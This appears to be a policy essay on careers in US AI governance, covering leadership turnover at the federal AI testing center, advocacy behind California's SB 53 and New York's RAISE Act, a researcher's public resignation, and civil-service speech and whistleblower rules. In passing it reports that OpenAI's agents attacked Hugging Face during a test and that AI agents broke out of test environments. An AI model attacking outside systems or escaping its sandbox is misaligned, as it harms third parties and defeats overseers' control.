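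Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, and had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His job at the institute was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. He is the clearest example of someone known for work on catastrophic AI risk taking a senior technical post in the US government. Unfortunately, there is little public information about how long he stayed or why he left.

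### Why Burns and Fall left

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company.

The Commerce Department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The article originally said Burns would leave the center, but a later correction removed that statement.

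These accounts conflict on whether Burns had started as director. They conflict less on why Commerce changed its mind, because Commerce never gave a reason. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions and Defense Secretary Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. But it is odd that anyone at the White House needed to discover where Burns had worked, since Anthropic was his most recent employer.

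No job protection would have helped him much. Whether he was an appointee or a career hire, he was days into the job.

Fall was a safer choice politically. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and then advised Commerce's deputy secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after he started. It gave no reason (Reuters, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*), but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary.

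That may be true, since a department without a director could temporarily appoint someone from its own front office. But in April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the official also said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for weeks, and Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it still hadn't named one. Raman was also running all of NIST, where he had been sworn in only on 30 June.

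The center's staff kept working through the turnover in directors. They published their assessment of GLM-5.2 three days before the news of Fall's resignation and their first assessment of Kimi K3 three days after it. A technical employee can evidently finish work while directors change, at least for a while.

### Staying in a job and starting one

In March 2025 a federal employee who had worked on AI governance for almost four years wrote to 80,000 Hours for advice. The employee had no leadership role and had doubted whether the job was doing much for responsible AI even before that year's upheaval. The employee asked whether to move to the Agriculture Department, leave for a company or nonprofit for the next four years, or stay until the government took the job away.

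In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser replied that the employee should stay if possible. She argued that few people in government understand AI and its risks, and that the shortage might get worse. She was less keen on a move to the Agriculture Department, which might be no more stable and would make little use of the employee's experience. If staying became unbearable, she suggested research organizations such as RAND, but warned that other departing officials would be competing for the same jobs.

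The same organization tells newcomers not to start in a low-level civil service job. The two pieces of advice are compatible because a newcomer has to pay costs that an existing employee has already paid. Suppose someone spends *E* months getting hired, needs *R* months to become useful, and stays *T* months in all. The share of that time in which they do useful work is

(T − R) / (E + T).

If it takes a year to get a government job and six months to learn it, a person who stays for one year spends 6 of those 24 months, or 25%, working fully trained. A person who stays for four years spends 42 of 60 months, or 70%. The employee who wrote the letter had already got in and learned the job, so nearly all of another year would be trained work. These figures are invented, and they leave out how much the work matters. A junior official might be fully trained and still have little influence, which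 is 80,000 Hours' main objection to starting at the bottom.

The employee was also harder to replace than a beginner would have been. During the hiring freeze, an agency that lost an AI policy specialist might not have been allowed to hire another. An applicant for a junior job often competes with people who would do it about as well.

The employee probably had more legal protection than most colleagues. Permanent staff usually gain career tenure after three years, and someone outside leadership was unlikely to be at the grades Trump later moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

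The adviser expected the government to become somewhat more stable, but the following fifteen months brought a record shutdown, thousands of layoff notices and the new schedule. Kratsios's testimony about the difficulty of hiring evaluators suggests that her point about scarce expertise still holds. Her advice was also general, since she couldn't know whether the employee's office did anything important. The employee's four years of experience are a reason to stay only if they make further work there more useful.

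### What a short stay costs

The testing center depends on companies that can refuse to cooperate, so its director needs to know the right people at each company and have their trust. Burns had no time to build these relationships as director, and Fall had three months. Each new director has to start again, while the companies' policy staff may stay the same. Over time, those staff probably come to know more than the center's director about what the two sides agreed.

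Short stays also leave work unfinished, as Ball's did, though a colleague who stays can continue some of it. When Sacks had gone and Krishnan was about to leave, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was the person continuing their work inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He had already worked with both men on AI policy in Congress. Anyone who expects to leave soon would benefit from finding such a colleague early.

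The formula above also shows why short posts suit some people better than others. A newcomer who needs six months to learn the job gets nothing done in a four-month stay. Ball got much more done in about the same time because he had prepared. For someone who hasn't prepared, it may not be worth spending a year pursuing a job that could last only a few months.

Burnout can lead officials to leave even when the law protects their jobs. The direct evidence about AI officials is thin, mainly one worried letter and an adviser's judgment that job insecurity and a difficult workplace "can really take its toll". But burnout is plausible, given that many federal employees worked without pay during the 43-day shutdown in 2025 and some received layoff notices. The adviser recommended talking to others in the same position, and she didn't think anyone should stay in a job that was making them miserable.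 When an agency can't refill the post, burnout also sets back work to reduce AI risk.

The most concrete benefit that outlasts the job is competitive status, which career employees usually get when they complete probation. It lets them return to the competitive civil service later without competing against the general public again, although the agency still needs permission to fill the post. People hired into Schedule Policy/Career from outside get it after two years. Appointees don't earn it, however senior they are. A career employee who is thinking of quitting after ten months might therefore benefit from staying two more.

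## Shaping policy without holding office

Much of the case for staying outside government is that people such as think-tank researchers can keep working on the same proposal after a new president takes office. Political appointees can lose their jobs when that happens, and few can count on two years with one subject. Two advocacy groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action, backed a California AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. They backed another in 2025, and it became law.

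Outsiders can also choose which lawmakers to address. Adam Billen of Encode testified for the second bill in California, according to a hearing transcript from the news nonprofit CalMatters. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that he also promoted a similar bill in New York. A federal official could hardly have lobbied two state legislatures in one year, especially under a president who wanted to restrict state AI laws.

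Outsiders can also disagree with the government in public. By May 2026 Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised rival presidents, had written a joint article in the New York Times. According to The Week's *AI*, they asked Congress for tighter chip controls, online protections for children and mandatory independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. Ball had left the White House partly to publish his ideas, and a serving adviser would have struggled to get the joint article approved.

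This freedom depends on funding. A foundation can lose interest in a subject as suddenly as a president can, and a group that relies on one donor may hesitate to criticize it.

### Research that officials adopt

Outside research changes policy most easily when it reaches an official who already needs an answer, though most research never does. In those cases, the researcher supplies a finding, a test or a worked-out design, and the official puts it into a rule or a bill.

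In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first AI safety bill and asked a group of experts to help design "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what advanced models can do. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then built the group's recommendations into his next one. The experts' report therefore mattered to both the governor who had asked for it and the senator who needed his signature.

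When no official is asking, researchers can look for proposals that also serve goals the government already has. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests three kinds:

- technologies that reduce risks from AI, such as AI-assisted vaccine development to counter engineered pathogens
- better government monitoring of what AI systems can do, which also helps officials who care about innovation or national security
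- preparation for an AI-related crisis, such as a wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, insists that the other benefit must be real. An official who discovers that a "growth" proposal had a different main purpose is unlikely to trust its author again.

The approach can also narrow what gets done, because officials may accept the part of a proposal that fits their own goals and drop the rest. Trump's national security staff were worried about AI models' hacking abilities, and his June 2026 order set up testing of those abilities. Someone mainly concerned about people losing control of AI could count that as progress, but it covers only part of the problem.

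### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

Advocacy groups that want a law can write one and find a legislator to introduce it. In California, an outside group that proposes or champions a bill is called its sponsor. The sponsor often helps draft the bill and testifies at hearings. Charities can lobby only within limits, which is one reason some set up a separate "action" organization for this work.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode, then called Encode Justice. It would have required risk assessments before developers used or released the most powerful models, according to a California Assembly analysis. It would also have banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

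Newsom accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill wasn't based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, according to the California Legislature.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower at first. An early California Senate analysis describes two main parts: protection for employees who report critical risks and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing service. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. The state Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May 2025. The vote is weak evidence of support for safety regulation, since most of the regulation had not yet been added.

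Wiener added the new provisions in July. They drew on the expert group's recommendations, as Encode AI (2025) noted when it welcomed them. They also wrote into law the safety testing and security practices that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to follow, according to Wiener's press release on the California Senate website. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener presenting the larger bill as industrial policy as well as a transparency measure.

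The California Legislature (2025) names the three groups as the bill's "source" in its floor analysis, which makes their role unusually visible. The analysis doesn't show who wrote which sentence, but the ideas are easier to trace. The whistleblower rules and CalCompute were in the sponsored bill from early on, while the transparency rules came largely from the experts and the companies' own promises.

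The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless Wiener changed it, and Anthropic supported it. Shortly before the final votes, lawmakers made two significant changes, according to a later California Assembly analysis. They barred local governments from regulating advanced models, and they dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

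The second change could matter a lot for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a model can do harm before its public release. State officials may learn about such a risk from the summaries, but outside researchers won't.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8. The bill became law on 29 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers, but leaves out the release restrictions and new agency in the earlier SB 1047.

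The advocates had therefore won a law requiring roughly what the leading companies said they were already doing. That is a smaller victory than SB 1047 would have been, but a company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead.

### How New York's bill shrank

SB 53 then became a template, which both helped and hurt its supporters. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill by state senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores. It barred companies from releasing a model if their own tests showed that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. "Critical harm" included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people.

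New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of an AI bill with nearly all of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reports that lawmakers won only a handful of additions to strengthen the bill.

The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. As in California, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue threshold replaced one based on computing power, so a small company that trains a very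 powerful model could escape rules meant for large developers.

Legislators who sponsor such a bill also take a political risk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws like this one, targeted Bores when he ran for Congress. A group that asks a legislator to sponsor its bill can expect opponents to target the legislator as well as the bill.

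### How often lobbying changes federal policy

Laws that passed are an unrepresentative sample, because few people write histories of bills that died in committee. The best-known attempt to correct for this is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, including many that had never made the news. They then interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002.

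On about 60% of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. When it did change, the change was usually substantial. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, partly because wealthy interests often had both wealthy allies and wealthy opponents.

Defenders of the status quo had the strongest advantage. Opponents of a change can stop it in a committee, on either floor of Congress or at the White House, while supporters have to win at every stage. This puts advocates of a federal AI safety law at a disadvantage, but those trying to stop Congress from overriding SB 53 are defending an existing policy and should have better odds.

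The weak effect of money is encouraging for small nonprofits that face AI companies, though they shouldn't rely on it too much. The study covered only issues that someone was already lobbying on, and money may affect which issues are lobbied on at all. The study also predates the current AI industry and the large political funds that can now threaten a legislator's seat.

Think tanks have an even harder time proving their worth. Andrew Selee, who wrote a guide to think-tank strategy, has remarked that most would fail if judged by the policies enacted. They can point instead to officials they briefed, ideas that entered the debate or bad proposals they helped stop. Those may be real achievements, but they are much easier for a think tank to claim than for a donor to check.

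### Jacob Coxon's resignation

An insider can warn the public about a danger without finding a sponsor or drafting a policy. Journalists spread the warning, and voters or lawmakers may then pressure the people who can address it, but the attention usually fades before anyone acts.

Jacob Coxon's warning got exceptional attention. Coxon, 27, had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He told his managers about his worries and considered moving to safety research, but decided that even that work would make him complicit in the race between the companies.

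On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In November the Associated Press wrote that Trump had made "a series of policy changes" after the resignation. The order of events in 2026 is clear enough:

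- May: The White House is considering a formal government review of new models before release, The Week reports.
- June: Trump orders a framework for overseeing the release of the most advanced models, after Anthropic has told the administration about Mythos.
- July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies sign an open letter asking the government to establish international safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026).
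- 8 September: Coxon announces his resignation.
- 10 September: Trump tells reporters he has no concerns about the pace of AI progress.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI and xAI back him.
- 15 September: Trump is still rejecting a slowdown and treats AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.
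- 24 September: China's president, Xi Jinping, is due at the White House, with AI expected to top the agenda.
- 29 September: Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.

The changes came after the resignation, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them. The administration had started moving toward oversight months before Coxon was known outside the industry. The Week, citing a journalist at The Verge, attributes the shift in May to Mythos, new AI rules in other countries and David Sacks's departure.

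There were also other pressures in September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* mentions the agents' hacking, Amodei's appeal and local opposition to data centers. Any of these, or the preparations for Xi's visit, could have been enough.

Trump's actions also fit poorly with what Coxon wanted. Coxon objected to the race toward superintelligence, while Trump told the new Force to keep America in the lead. The accord is voluntary, and Trump ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. If the resignation did influence Trump, it led him to measures that let the companies continue.

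An indirect effect, through Amodei, is easier to believe. He published his appeal four days after the posts by Coxon, his former employee, and the attention they drew may have made it easier for him to speak or harder to stay silent. But he might have been planning the appeal for weeks. Evidence from inside the government would settle much of this. If White House staff drafted the accord before 8 September, Coxon can't have prompted it. The case for his influence would be much stronger if an official recalled that work began because of his posts.

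The Los Angeles Times reports that Coxon's warning led journalists to question Trump within days. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify on 5 October, while the council was considering bills that would reward AI whistleblowers and require outside checks of some systems, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the same hearing only after the speaker's office warned them of subpoenas, which Coxon had no power to issue.

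His effect on Congress is less certain. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same bill, but a summer of hacking incidents had also encouraged that shift. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill the day after Coxon's posts, though he had already been calling for AI safeguards.

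Coxon's example is an unreliable guide for anyone thinking of resigning, because other resignations went almost unnoticed. Joe Benton left Anthropic's alignment team about two weeks before Coxon's posts became famous, and made his departure public only afterward. Coxon was also lucky in his timing, because the public had just learned that AI agents could break out of their test environments. A resignation is also hard to repeat, because the person gives up the inside position that made the warning credible.

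### Supplying people to a new administration

Outside organizations also influence policy by employing people who later join the government. They give experts somewhere to work while the other party is in power, let them develop proposals, and introduce them to the people who will choose the next administration's staff. Georgetown's technology policy center did this for Buchanan before 2021.

Russell Vought is the clearest recent example, though he worked on government itself rather than AI. He ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in Trump's first term, founded a think tank when Trump lost office, and wrote the chapter on the Executive Office of the President in the Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership* (2023). He returned to run OMB in 2025. Another chapter called for bringing back Schedule F, the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career, but Trump had created Schedule F himself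 and might have brought it back without the book. Vought's return probably affected how thoroughly the administration carried out such ideas more than whether it adopted them.

This channel fails when the wrong party wins or the new president prefers other people. Trump first put Sacks and Krishnan, both technology investors, in charge of AI policy, and specialists in testing AI models had no comparable position. A think tank can improve its chances by employing people from both parties, but each employee still has to wait for their own party to win. Someone who joins a think tank hoping for a White House job should therefore want to do the think-tank work for its own sake.

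### When someone else has to carry it out

The main objection to all this work is that outsiders have to hand it to others, who decide what to do with it. Ball and Buchanan asked for mandatory audits, and four months later the White House and six companies agreed on voluntary ones. The article may have had nothing to do with the accord, but either way, the people who wrote the accord decided whether audits would be compulsory. California's advocates have a similar problem with the confidential summaries, because state officials will read them and decide whether to respond.

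An outsider can also misjudge what an agency can do. A think tank may propose that the federal testing center examine every powerful model before release, without working out how many engineers that would take. The center's staff would notice the problem immediately, but they might not see the proposal until it was in a bill.

Officials seldom have time to design a policy during a crisis, so someone has to do it in advance. Serving officials have little time for that either. John Kingdon, the political scientist who popularized the idea of a policy window, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that specialists develop solutions long before a problem becomes urgent, and that once it does, politicians look for one that already exists. Whittlestone therefore recommends drafting AI rules that have no chance of being adopted today, so that they are ready after an accident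 or a startling new capability.

By September 2026 one such proposal, the Frontier Act, was before Congress. The bipartisan House bill would put independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" to shut down agents in an emergency. Garekar nonetheless thought major AI safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. If she is right, what Congress passes afterward will depend heavily on which drafts are ready and how good they are.

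Being ready can also help a weaker draft. When New York's governor wanted a different RAISE Act, California had just enacted a weaker law that could serve as a complete alternative. Advocates who want a strict law might therefore also prepare a fallback version that separates the provisions they most want to keep from those they could give up.

Some ideas from outside government can take effect without any official carrying them out. Arnold & Porter points out that voluntary commitments such as the September accord can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might one day ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. An engineer who shows companies how to run a good audit could help set that standard.

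## Speech, loyalty and the risk of doing harm

A government job limits what people may say in public, which problems they work on and how private their messages are. An official who dislikes the administration's AI policy usually has to object in private, and may then have to help carry it out.

### The duty to carry out policy

Officials have to follow lawful instructions whether or not they agree with them. An executive order puts this duty in writing for career staff in Schedule Policy/Career, the category of policy jobs without the usual job protection. The order, printed in Federal Register (2025), requires them to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability", within the limits of their constitutional oath, and makes failing to do so grounds for dismissal. It doesn't require them to support the president personally or politically.

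An analyst can warn that a chip export rule is dangerous and still meet this standard by drafting it competently. Deliberately stalling the rule would not meet it, and OPM gives "intentionally subverting Presidential directives" as a reason for removal. Many cases are less clear, such as when an evaluator asks for another month of testing and the manager must decide whether the request is caution or obstruction.

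Political appointees face a higher expectation of loyalty. Trump's order creating Schedule G, one category of such appointees, tells the Veterans Affairs secretary to consider whether candidates would be "suitable exponents of the President's policies" (Ballotpedia, *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service*, 2025). The order applies that test only to Veterans Affairs, but the phrase describes most appointees' jobs well. Fellows have to satisfy their host office.

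Officials also no longer decide how they spend their time. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes a first morning at OSTP when three congressional offices want help with draft laws and 27 interest groups and lobbyists want meetings. Someone who joined to work on loss of control over AI has to answer these requests first.

### Speaking in public

Ball found that whatever he said counted as a statement by "The White House". He also had to fill in a three-page form before attending any event.

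The First Amendment gives officials only partial protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court held that public employees may speak as citizens on matters of public concern, but that courts must weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its services. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it held that the Constitution doesn't protect what employees say as part of their official duties. An evaluator therefore has some constitutional protection if she warns of a danger in an article she writes at home, but none if she does so in a memo to her boss.

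In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement for new and existing federal staff that would cover drafts and internal deliberations that aren't already public. Most civil servants don't currently sign such an agreement, according to Montana Public Radio's *Tired of leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026). OPM says the agreement only restates existing duties and leaves whistleblowers' rights intact. Ray Limon, a former federal lawyer and personnel official, fears that the broad wording would discourage lawful disclosures.

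Federal workers who violate the Trump administration's nondisclosure agreement could lose their jobs and become ineligible for future federal employment or contractor work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration demands federal worker NDAs in new crackdown on leaks*. That would hurt anyone who hopes to move between an agency and an evaluator with federal contracts. The agreement was still a proposal in mid-November, and two House Democrats had introduced a bill to deny it funding, according to Wagner (2026), *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*.

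### Political activity

The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts political activity by executive branch staff, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, partisan candidate or partisan group. Arguing that AI companies need stricter oversight doesn't normally count.

Most federal employees may campaign in their free time, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. An engineer at the federal testing center could spend a Saturday knocking on doors for a congressional candidate who wants AI regulation. She couldn't raise money for him at any time, or post her support online while on duty.

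Career senior executives and staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the National Security Agency (NSA) and some other bodies face tighter limits. They may donate and attend rallies but can't campaign for a party or its candidates. Special government employees, such as David Sacks when he was Trump's AI czar, are covered only while doing government business.

The Hatch Act also covers researchers on loan to an agency, because federal law treats them as employees for this purpose. Federal staff on loan to Congress stay covered, but unpaid student interns are exempt, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act FAQs*.

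Penalties include dismissal and a ban on federal employment for up to five years, but enforcement is weaker at the top. The Merit Systems Protection Board decides most employees' penalties, while findings about cabinet members go to the president, according to UA.News' *At least nine Trump cabinet members named in complaints*. IBTimes UK's *Nine of Trump's 15 Cabinet Secretaries Accused of Breaking Federal Law* reports that by autumn 2026 at least nine secretaries faced complaints over campaign appearances, though nobody had found a violation. A cabinet secretary's behavior is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for a junior employee.

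### Official messages and public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Ball learned on his first day at OSTP that the Act covered everything he wrote on official devices, because OSTP legally counts as an agency. He warned that an official's "most bitter political enemies" have a right to read all of it except classified messages.

A reader of Hyperdimensional replied that this right to request records begins only five years after an administration ends, because officials had told him to wait that long for emails from 2017 and 2018. Both accounts could describe real rules. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from OSTP and OMB immediately. Records of the NSC and the president's closest staff fall under the Presidential Records Act, which imposes the five-year wait, and the reader may have requested some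 of those.

Ball's warning is also too broad, because agencies may withhold many internal deliberations. A frank memo against a chip rule might therefore stay private, but its author can't count on it. So cautious officials phone instead of writing, which makes it harder to prove later that they objected.

### Reporting wrongdoing

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It generally doesn't protect disagreement with a lawful policy, so an official who thinks looser chip controls will speed up a dangerous race probably isn't protected by it for saying so. An evaluator has a much better claim to protection if she reports that her managers hid a test in which a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen.

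The law also excludes policy-making and confidential posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). It therefore doesn't cover most of the appointees who see AI policy being made. Career staff in the new schedule must take retaliation complaints to their own agency, though Kupor said "the whistleblower protections are there" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

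Employees of federal contractors and grantees have separate protection when they report wrongdoing to Congress. In November 2026, Trump ordered contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their government work. The order doesn't change employees' rights, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), though managers may be unsure how to treat an employee who has talked to a committee.

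| Post | Campaigning in free time | Public access to messages | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP appointee | Yes, without fundraising | On request, with exemptions | Usually none under the main law |
| NSC staff | No, but may donate | Five years after the president leaves | Depends on the appointment |
| Engineer at the testing center | Yes, without fundraising | On request, with exemptions | Office of Special Counsel |
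| Official in Schedule Policy/Career | Yes, without fundraising | On request, with exemptions | Own agency |
| Researcher on loan to an agency | Yes, without fundraising | On request, with exemptions | Unclear, possibly the law for grantees |
| Fellow at a private think tank | Yes, unless the employer or funder objects | None, except for messages sent to agencies | Depends on contracts and state law |

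### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to try to fix things first.

Hirschman started from a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. He concluded that exit had weakened voice, because the customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. Public money also made the lost revenue easy to ignore.

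An agency can lose the staff who worry most about AI risk, because they have the strongest reason to resign over a reckless policy. Each resignation leaves fewer people to argue against the next reckless policy.

Hirschman also thought voice works better when the speaker might leave. Someone who would never leave is easy to ignore. A model evaluator whom an AI company would readily hire can credibly threaten to leave, but the threat fails if her superiors would be glad to see her go.

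An official who resigns still has to live with the government's AI policy, unlike a rail customer who can escape bad trains by switching to trucks. Hirschman saw that being unable to escape a policy gives people a reason to keep arguing about it, either from inside or after they leave.

### Ways to object

Suppose the Commerce Department tells a career analyst to draft a rule that lets China buy more advanced chips. She believes the rule will increase the risk of catastrophe.

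She gives up the least by arguing inside the department. She may get a dangerous product removed from the list or add a condition on who can buy it. The federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed said they had often stopped harmful policies, but those harms were unintended. If the president wants China to have the chips, her superiors may have already considered everything in her memo.

Internal critics can also become ineffective. James Thomson, an Asia specialist in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalating the war, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the official devil's advocate. They listened to him occasionally, felt they had considered the alternative, and continued to escalate.

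Dissenting in public while still in the job is much riskier. In *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*, Mehta (2026) reports that fifteen employees of the Environmental Protection Agency say it unlawfully suspended them for signing a public "declaration of dissent". Even if they win, they will have spent months fighting their employer.

Leaking can work quickly, as it did against Trump's order on state AI laws. That leak came before the text was final and reached people the president listened to. A leak about chip exports might reach allies in Congress who could also sway him.

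A leaker can be fired, and can be prosecuted if the material is classified. Daniel Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison for giving newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. A judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, which other leakers can't count on. Leaks also lead officials to share drafts with fewer people, as Dean Ball did with the AI Action Plan, which leaves fewer experts to catch mistakes.

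Evidence of wrongdoing can go to Congress instead. In September 2026, Senators Alex Padilla and Chuck Schumer published a Homeland Security whistleblower's report that agents might be breaking state laws while checking voter records, according to The UnPopulist's *The Trump Administration Is Encouraging Illegal Acts by Government Employees and Agencies* (2026). The senators demanded a halt but couldn't impose one. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so committees will be better able to follow up on such reports. But the analyst's objection to a lawful chip rule would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

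Resigning quietly preserves friendships and future jobs but gives the public little information. Chris Fall gave no reason for leaving the testing center (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). Sriram Krishnan gave none for leaving the White House and called his time there "the privilege of a lifetime" (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026). There is no evidence that either man left in protest, but outsiders couldn't have told if one had.

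The best-known American case of resigning publicly happened on 20 October 1973, when President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused too. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox that evening, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

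Richardson was famous, the order was easy to understand, and the press was already following Watergate. An unknown analyst who resigns over a chip rule would have none of these advantages. Few people who resign get as much attention as Jacob Coxon did. The analyst might also lose the chance to work for the president's party again. If the proposed nondisclosure agreement took effect, she might be unable to explain her reasons in detail. Its restrictions would last five years after she left, according to The Contrarian's *The Trump Administration's March to the Spoils System*, an opinion piece by critics of the plan.

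This analyst's best first step is probably to argue her case inside government. Resigning makes more sense if she loses the argument and would otherwise have to write the rule herself.

### Serving an administration one disagrees with

One reason to serve such an administration is that the replacement might be worse, but the strength of this reason depends on the job. If a careful evaluator leaves the testing center, the department may replace her with someone less careful or leave the post empty, and either could increase risk. If the job is to write a harmful rule, a vacancy may be better, because a skilled official would only help the rule take effect sooner. Both considerations applied to Bork. Richardson and Ruckelshaus wouldn't fire Cox themselves, but they urged Bork to stay because they feared the Justice Department would be left without leaders.

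An official may also moderate a policy from within. Junior officials seldom change a policy's direction, but senior officials with five minutes per decision often approve what a junior colleague has written. 80,000 Hours argues that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference because decision makers defer to experts. This argument is plausible for technical details, such as which models a test covers, but much less so for whether to slow AI development.

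Working for an administration can also lend it credibility. If a well-known safety researcher joins the testing center, the public may assume that the government has dangerous models under control. This is mainly a problem for prominent people, because a junior analyst has little reputation to lend. But a famous researcher also has more power to moderate policy than a junior analyst, who has little.

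Officials' views may also drift while they are in government. Ball calls White House work "dopaminergic" and writes that staff turn into symbols of power, which changes how they treat others. Thomson described a related "effectiveness trap", in which officials keep quiet about one issue to preserve their influence over the next. They may do this repeatedly and never use that influence. A change of mind can also be a sign of learning, and other people may recognize whether an official has learned or drifted before the official does.

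Someone taking such a job could write down beforehand what they would refuse to do and give the list to a friend outside government. Richardson made a stronger commitment before taking office by promising the Senate that he would protect the special prosecutor's independence, so he knew where his limit was when Nixon's order came.

The remaining argument for staying in government is that someone sensible should be there during a crisis. Hirschman himself suggested, with some irony, that when a powerful state follows a dangerous course, it helps if some of its more enlightened officials are too spineless to resign, because they will still be in office when disaster threatens.

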